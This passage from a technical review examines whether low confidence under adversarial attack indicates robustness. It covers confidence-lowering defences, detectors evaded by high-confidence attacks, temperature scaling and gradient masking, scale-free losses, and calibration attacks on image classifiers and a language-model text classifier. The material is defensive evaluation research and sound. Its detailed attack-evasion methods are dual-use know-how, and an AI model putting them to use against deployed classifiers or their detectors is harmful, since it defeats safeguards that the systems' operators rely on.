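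That 0.65 is still far below the values of about 0.96 that Grabinski and colleagues report for robust networks under PGD, but the two studies compare different images. Suppose a robust two-class network has clean margins of 0.5, 3 and 5 on three photographs, and an attack lowers each by 1.5. The network then gives one wrong answer at 73% confidence and two right answers at 82% and 97%. Grabinski and colleagues compare the attacked images with each other, and there confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. Stutz and colleagues instead compare the wrong answer with the answer on the clean version of the same photograph, which has only 62% confidence, so the wrong answer ranks higher.

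### Lowering confidence around noise

Hein and colleagues had earlier tried to lower confidence without attacking any photographs in training. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), fills half of each batch with noise images $Z$. Some are training photographs with scrambled pixels, and the others have random colours. After blurring them and stretching their contrast, the method searches the neighbourhood of each for the point where the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there:

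$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \; + \; \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_{\lVert u-Z \rVert_\infty \leq 0.3} \; \max_k \, \log p_k(u)\right]$$

A simpler variant lowers confidence on the noise images themselves, without the search. Hein and colleagues measured the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Images | Ordinary | Noise without the search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
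| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacked test photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

ACET did not harm accuracy. The test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the other two networks.

Adversarial noise is made by changing a noise image to raise the network's confidence in any class. Such an image has no right label, so training can lower the confidence towards 10% throughout its neighbourhood without contradicting anything else the network has to learn. But an attacked test photograph is made from a picture on which the network should be confident. ACET never trains on attacked photographs, so the 63.3% measures how far the effect of training on noise carries over to them.

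The benefit carries over only partly to photographs. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the clean photographs, the ACET network also accepts 59.0% of the attacked ones, and the AUC is 0.512, close to chance. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the attack ran for only 80 steps, and Stutz and colleagues needed many more against networks they had trained to give low confidence on attacked inputs.

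Training on attacked photographs generalises to noise much better. Stutz and colleagues started from random images and maximised confidence within a perturbation limit of 0.03. The CCAT network accepted none of the resulting images, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%. Neither method can keep confidence low at every distance, because the theorem on ReLU networks still applies far outside the range of valid images.

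### An attacker who knows the threshold

A 90% threshold rejects almost all DeepFool examples, because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. In the two-class linear example, the boundary is 0.67 from the photograph. An attacker who knows the threshold can continue to a distance of 1.4, where the dog logit leads by 2.2 and confidence in dog is 90%. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker only has to raise $\kappa$ from 0 to 2.2. The defence would therefore get a perfect score in a test that used only $\kappa = 0$. Adding the upper limit on logits that Ozbulak and colleagues proposed wouldn't stop this attacker either.

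Detectors that use other signals can have the same weakness. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested three leading detectors on adversarial examples with varying confidence, and all three performed poorly. One estimates the local dimension of the data in the network's hidden layers, another combines the data's density in those layers with a measure of the network's uncertainty, and the third uses the distance between an input's hidden values and those typical of each class. Yang and colleagues suggest that the traits these detectors rely on may be typical only of adversarial examples near the decision boundary.

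Their own first detector failed in the same way. It blacks out the pixels of an image one at a time, records how much the probability of the predicted class drops, and flags the image if these drops vary widely. If blacking out a pixel lowers the logit margin from 0.5 to 0, the probability falls from 62% to 50%, but the same reduction from a margin of 10 lowers the probability by only 0.003 percentage points. A confident adversarial example therefore produces drops as small and uniform as those of a confident clean photograph.

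Yang and colleagues responded by also measuring the effect of each pixel on neurons in the middle layers, where they found signs of uncertainty even when the output was confident. They combined the measurements using a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images, and report that this version detects adversarial examples with a mix of confidence levels well. Varying the confidence is a milder test than an attack designed against the detector itself.

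Stutz and colleagues tested two of the three detectors, those based on local dimension and on distance to typical values, on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03. For each photograph, they kept the adversarial example that best evaded the detector. With thresholds that accepted 99% of correct predictions on clean photographs, the error rates were 99.0% for local dimension and 94.1% for distance. While running, the attacks used only the classifier's output, so an attack that also targeted the detector's score might do even better.

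### Checking whether a label survives small changes

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* examines a detector that alters each image slightly in six ways: rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, random noise and JPEG compression. The consistency score is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

where $S$ is the share of the six changes that leave the label intact, and $D$ is the average change in the highest probability. If five of the six changes preserve the label and the probability moves by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89. If only two preserve it and the probability moves by 0.30, the score is 0.52.

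On clean images, the score predicted mistakes less well than confidence did. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, however, it separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Confidence was usually higher on the attacked images, so a confidence threshold would have tended to reject the clean images first.

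The paper also proves that a change that moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$ can alter the label only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$. A wrong label with a margin of 10 therefore stays the same if the logits move by less than 7.07. An attacker can exploit this by increasing the margin, or by choosing perturbations that keep the logits nearly constant under the six changes. According to the paper, an attacker who penalises instability can evade the detector, but the attack then succeeds much less often.

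## Does low confidence under attack show that a model is robust?

Su and colleagues judged their three networks more robust on the original CIFAR-10 images than on Kaggle's version because the one-pixel attack succeeded less often on the originals and the networks were less confident when fooled. Success rate and confidence can rank networks differently. On the original images, the untargeted attack fooled AllConv least often, but VGG16 had the lowest confidence when fooled.

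Mean confidence, reported alongside the success rate at a given budget, adds some information about how far past the decision boundary the fooled images end up. But it measures that distance in logits, and networks differ in how fast their logits change as an image changes.

### Lower confidence with the same boundary

Anyone who runs a classifier can change its confidence by dividing all the logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

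$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature, like multiplying the linear classifier's weights, changes no label, so every adversarial example remains adversarial and stays at the same distance from the original photograph. With two classes, a logit margin of 4.6 gives the wrong label 99% confidence. A temperature of 4 reduces the margin to 1.15 and the confidence to 76%, and a temperature of 46 reduces them to 0.1 and 52%. Low confidence on adversarial examples therefore can't show by itself that a model is robust.

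### Attacks that fail because the logits are too large

Rescaling can stop an attack from finding the boundary, even though it doesn't move the boundary. Gradient attacks on the usual loss push up each wrong class's logit in proportion to its probability. If a two-class network has a clean margin of 500, the wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-217}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't store a positive number much below $10^{-45}$, so the gradient is rounded to zero. FGSM and PGD still work with a tiny gradient because they use only its sign, but a gradient of exactly zero gives them no direction.

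Defensive distillation (Papernot et al., 2016) produces such logits. It trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs the second at temperature 1. If the margin is 5 after the logits are divided by a training temperature of 100, it is 500 at temperature 1. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) describe the method as defeated and say it gave a false sense of security, citing Carlini and Wagner's attack.

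A newer experiment probably shows the same effect without distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained ResNet50s on clean CIFAR-10 images at different temperatures and attacked them all at temperature 1 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the models' accuracies.

| Training temperature | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
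|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

When a network is trained at a temperature of 100, PGD barely reduces its accuracy, but the Carlini-Wagner attack reduces it to 37.32%. Even that figure may be too high, because the same attack left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

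Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD results to the positions of the classes. At high temperatures, an image's features lie about equally far from all the wrong classes, so PGD pushes towards all of them and has no good direction to follow. This explanation seems too weak to account for an accuracy of 94%, because pushing towards the average wrong class also pushes away from the right one. They also observed that PGD hardly changed the logits of the high-temperature networks, as one would expect if the gradient had vanished.

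The sudden jump between temperatures 10 and 30 also fits this explanation. In the two-class case, the gradient rounds to zero at a margin of roughly 100. If training produces a margin of about 7 after the logits are divided by the temperature, the margin at temperature 1 is 70 for the network trained at temperature 10 and 210 for the one trained at 30. Xuan and colleagues say that attacking at temperature 1 keeps the gradients from weakening, but for a network trained at 50 it weakens them. Running PGD again with the logits divided by the training temperature would show whether this explanation is correct.

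### Low success and low confidence on the same classifier

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran such a test on text classifiers. They took a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and made two copies, one with a very high temperature and one with a very low one. All three versions agree on the label for every review. The attack replaces words with synonyms chosen using the model's probabilities.

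| Version | Confidence on attacked reviews | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the attacker adjusts the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.04% | 20.42% | not needed |
| High temperature | 50.00004% | 25.17% | 20.86% |
| Low temperature | 99.95% | 59.29% | 20.90% |

The high-temperature copy is no more robust than the original, although it has both a lower attack success rate and lower confidence, the combination that Su and colleagues read as robustness. Its probabilities change so little from one wording to the next that the attack has trouble ranking candidate words. Its apparent advantage was larger against an attack that changes single characters, with 32.18% accuracy compared with the original's 20.11%.

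The attacker recovers the lost successes by searching on a copy with a better temperature, then submitting the resulting text to the original classifier. Raina and colleagues chose this temperature in two ways. First, they calibrated the classifier on clean reviews, which was enough for the overconfident copy but left the underconfident one at 27.58%. Second, they tried different temperatures and kept the one at which the attack succeeded most often, which produced the last column of the table.

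A developer can create the same illusion by accident. When Raina and colleagues added gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients during training, to a form of adversarial training, accuracy under the synonym attack rose from 26.70% to 64.45%. Calibration brought it down to 25.20%. Training at a high temperature did give some benefit that remained after calibration. At a temperature of 200, accuracy rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, a far smaller gain than Xuan and colleagues measured with PGD on images.

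### Losses that don't depend on the scale

An attack can avoid the problem by using logits instead of probabilities. The Carlini-Wagner objective uses the gap between two logits, which has the same slope however large the gap is. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the best value of the constant $c$, but the attack searches for $c$ anyway.

AutoAttack includes a loss that removes the scale altogether, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

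$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $y$ is the right class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Any common factor cancels. The invented cat photograph from the start, with seven further logits of 0, shows the difference:

| Image | Cat, dog and frog logits | Usual loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5, 3, 1 | 0.18 | −0.5 |
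| Clean, logits × 100 | 500, 300, 100 | 0 after rounding | −0.5 |
| Attacked | 4, 6, 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Attacked, logits × 100 | 400, 600, 100 | 200 | 0.4 |

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is positive when the predicted label is wrong, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is the same for both versions of the network. It needs at least three classes.

Xuan and colleagues argue that the DLR isn't an untargeted attack because it selects the strongest wrong class as its target. They concede that their networks aren't robust to targeted attacks. This distinction doesn't matter for robust accuracy, because any label change within the perturbation budget counts as a failure.

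A scale-free loss doesn't fix the misleading gradients that may arise when a defence adds random layers or steps without a usable derivative. Galloway and colleagues mention averaging the gradient over several runs to deal with randomness. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

### What confidence adds when the comparison is fair

Suppose the four networks below, all versions of the two-class linear classifier, face the same attack on the same images with a budget of 8/255. The third responds half as strongly to the attack as the first. The second differs from the first only in the scale of its logits, as does the fourth from the third.

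| Network | Clean margin | Margin after the attack | Confidence in dog | Smallest change that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −2.2 | 90% | 3.8/255 |
| Original, logits ÷ 4 | 0.5 | −0.55 | 63% | 3.8/255 |
| Less sensitive | 2 | −0.1 | 52% | 7.6/255 |
| Less sensitive, logits × 30 | 60 | −3 | 95% | 7.6/255 |

The first and third networks have the same clean margin, and between these two, lower confidence does reflect greater robustness, because the attack only just crosses the boundary. But the fourth network is the most confident in its wrong prediction, even though fooling it takes a perturbation twice as large as fooling the first. The success rate at 8/255 doesn't distinguish the networks either, because it is 100% for all four, but a test at 5/255 would.

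The clean margin supplies the missing scale. If the margin falls at a constant rate from $m$ to $m'$ over a budget $\epsilon$, the label changes at

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{\epsilon}{1 - m'/m}$$

Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves $m'/m$ unchanged. The ratio is −1.1 for the first two networks, which gives an estimated distance of 3.8/255 for both. With two classes, the margins can be calculated from the confidences using $m = \log(p/(1-p))$, unless the confidences round to 100%. Real networks are nonlinear, so the formula gives only a rough estimate, and a minimum-norm attack is a better way to find the distance.

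Calibrating each network on clean images first would also help. It would give the first two networks identical confidences, since they differ only by a constant factor. Comparing attacks on a single network doesn't require calibration. If two attacks with the same budget fool the network on the same images, the one that produces higher confidence has usually pushed the images further past the decision boundary, at least until the confidence saturates.

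### Does overconfidence make a model vulnerable?

Galloway and colleagues claim that overconfident models are more likely to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. They propose strong weight decay and low-precision numbers to give a network less freedom far from its training data.

The confidence measurements come from images that started as random pixels and were changed until a CIFAR-10 network became as confident as possible in a chosen class. Two large networks that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained reached 100% confidence on unrecognisable images. A small network trained with strong weight decay and PGD examples reached only 28.6% to 53.6%, and its images looked more like real objects.

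The small network was nevertheless less robust. Under PGD at 8/255, its accuracy fell from 56% to about 40%, compared with 45.8% for the large network under the same attack. Galloway and colleagues stress that the small network kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (72%) with 1.5% as many weights. That is impressive for its size, but it doesn't show that the more confident network was easier to fool.

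Their other experiments vary numerical precision without reporting confidence under attack. On ImageNet, a 32-bit ResNet-18 misclassified 97.9% of photographs under FGSM at 2/255. The low-precision versions misclassified between 96.8% and 97.9%, although their clean error was up to 21 percentage points higher. Among linear classifiers for handwritten 3s and 7s, the one with the best clean accuracy fell from 97.0% to 18.8% under FGSM, while an 8-bit one fell from 95.8% to 84.8%. These results suggest that fitting the test set slightly better can greatly reduce robustness, but they don't isolate the effect of confidence.

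Overconfidence and vulnerability may still go together because they share causes. Weak regularisation allows large logits and can also tilt the decision boundary towards the data, as Tanay and Griffin found. Adversarial training tends to reduce both vulnerability and confidence in wrong answers. Changing the temperature of a trained network is a cleaner test of whether overconfidence causes vulnerability, because it changes only the confidence, and it removes no adversarial examples. Penalising confidence during training can still improve robustness, but only because it changes the weights, which moves the boundary.

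### Attacks on the confidence itself

An attacker can also change the network's confidence without changing its predicted label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four ways of doing this in *Calibration Attacks*. In all four, the network must give the attacked image the same label, $k$, that it gave the original.

- The underconfidence attack lowers the lead $p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j$.
- The overconfidence attack lowers $1 - p_k$.
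- The maximum miscalibration attack makes the network less confident where it is right and more confident where it is wrong, so it requires the true labels.
- The random confidence attack picks a random target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

They built black-box versions on Square Attack and white-box versions on PGD. The black-box results on CIFAR-100, for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer (ViT) with 93.5%, were:

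| Attack | ResNet-50: confidence | ResNet-50: ECE | ViT: confidence | ViT: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 88.2% | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 40.4% | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 97.4% | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 43.1% | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 47.1% | 0.549 |

The underconfidence attack halved the ResNet-50's confidence without changing any of its predictions, using about 74 queries per image. The overconfidence attack improved the transformer's calibration because the transformer had been underconfident before the attack.

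In theory, maximum miscalibration can raise the ECE to $1 - q/K$, or 0.99 here, for a network with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes. Every right answer would need 1% confidence and every wrong one 100%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the attack's shortfall from this maximum to the limited number of attack steps. The objective probably contributes too, because the lead over the second class reaches zero when two classes tie at 50%, and the objective then does not push the confidence further down towards 1%.

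Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 predictions near 90%, lowering confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it towards 100% took 36.5. Part of the reason is that each percentage point requires a larger change in the margin (the gap between the logits) as confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% changes the margin by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4.

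Underconfident adversarial images are harder to detect than ordinary ones. A detector based on the local dimension of the data separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.90, but its AUC for underconfident images was only 0.54.

### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives a selection for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

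| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling divides every image's logits by the same number, so it can't raise confidence in right answers while lowering it in wrong ones. Adversarial training helps somewhat but lowers accuracy by about nine points. Three networks from the RobustBench ranking had an ECE between 0.21 and 0.25 after the attack, but they were badly calibrated even before it.

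Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range. It relies on the network being right most of the time. Suppose that under attack, 88% of the predictions are right and the method gives them 90% confidence, while the other 12% are wrong and have 100% confidence. The ECE is then 0.88 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.21, close to the measured value. But the wrong predictions still have the highest confidence, so a confidence threshold would reject the right ones first.

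### Right answers with almost no confidence

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* describes a related white-box attack that seeks the right label with as little confidence as possible. It minimises

$$L = -\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

The first term favours the right class $y$, and the second favours equal probabilities. The minimum lies at

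$$p_y = \frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda/K}{1+\lambda} \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, the right class gets 25% confidence and each other class gets 8.3%. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence further, but it also shrinks the right class's lead over each other class, which is $1/(1+\lambda)$, so a search that stops a little early may end on a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose.

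At a budget of 0.03, the attack left mean confidence 69 percentage points below accuracy for a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 and 24 points below for a VGG19. Images made on one network didn't make another underconfident, and the second network's mean confidence stayed 1.5 to 7 points above its accuracy. An ordinary attack got the Samoyed photograph classified as "Eskimo" with high confidence. With the same budget, the inverse attack kept the right label but cut ResNet50's confidence from 40.1% to 2.3%.

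The proposed defence trains on these underconfident images with their correct labels. Combined with adversarial training, it was about as accurate under PGD as adversarial training alone and better calibrated under the inverse attack. CCAT, which trains a network to lower its confidence near its training images, was especially easy to make underconfident. These comparisons come from plotted curves, because the preprint's two tables comparing the defences are blank.

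### What to report beside mean confidence

A report on robustness should start with robust accuracy at several budgets, or with the smallest perturbation that changes each label. At least one attack should use a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Another easy check is to repeat the gradient attack with the logits divided by several temperatures. If the success rate rises, the original attack was failing for numerical reasons.

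A report of mean confidence should include the number of images averaged, the attack's stopping rule, and the confidence on the same images before the attack. A comparison of two networks should average only over images on which the attack fools both, and should preferably give confidences before and after calibration on clean data. Logit margins are more useful than percentages once the confidence rounds to 100%.

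Evaluations should report confidence on correct predictions separately from confidence on wrong ones. The inverse attack or a calibration attack can leave a network's accuracy intact but lower its confidence so much that it becomes useless to a system that acts only on confident answers. A single mean over all attacked images would mix this failure with low confidence in wrong answers, which is desirable.
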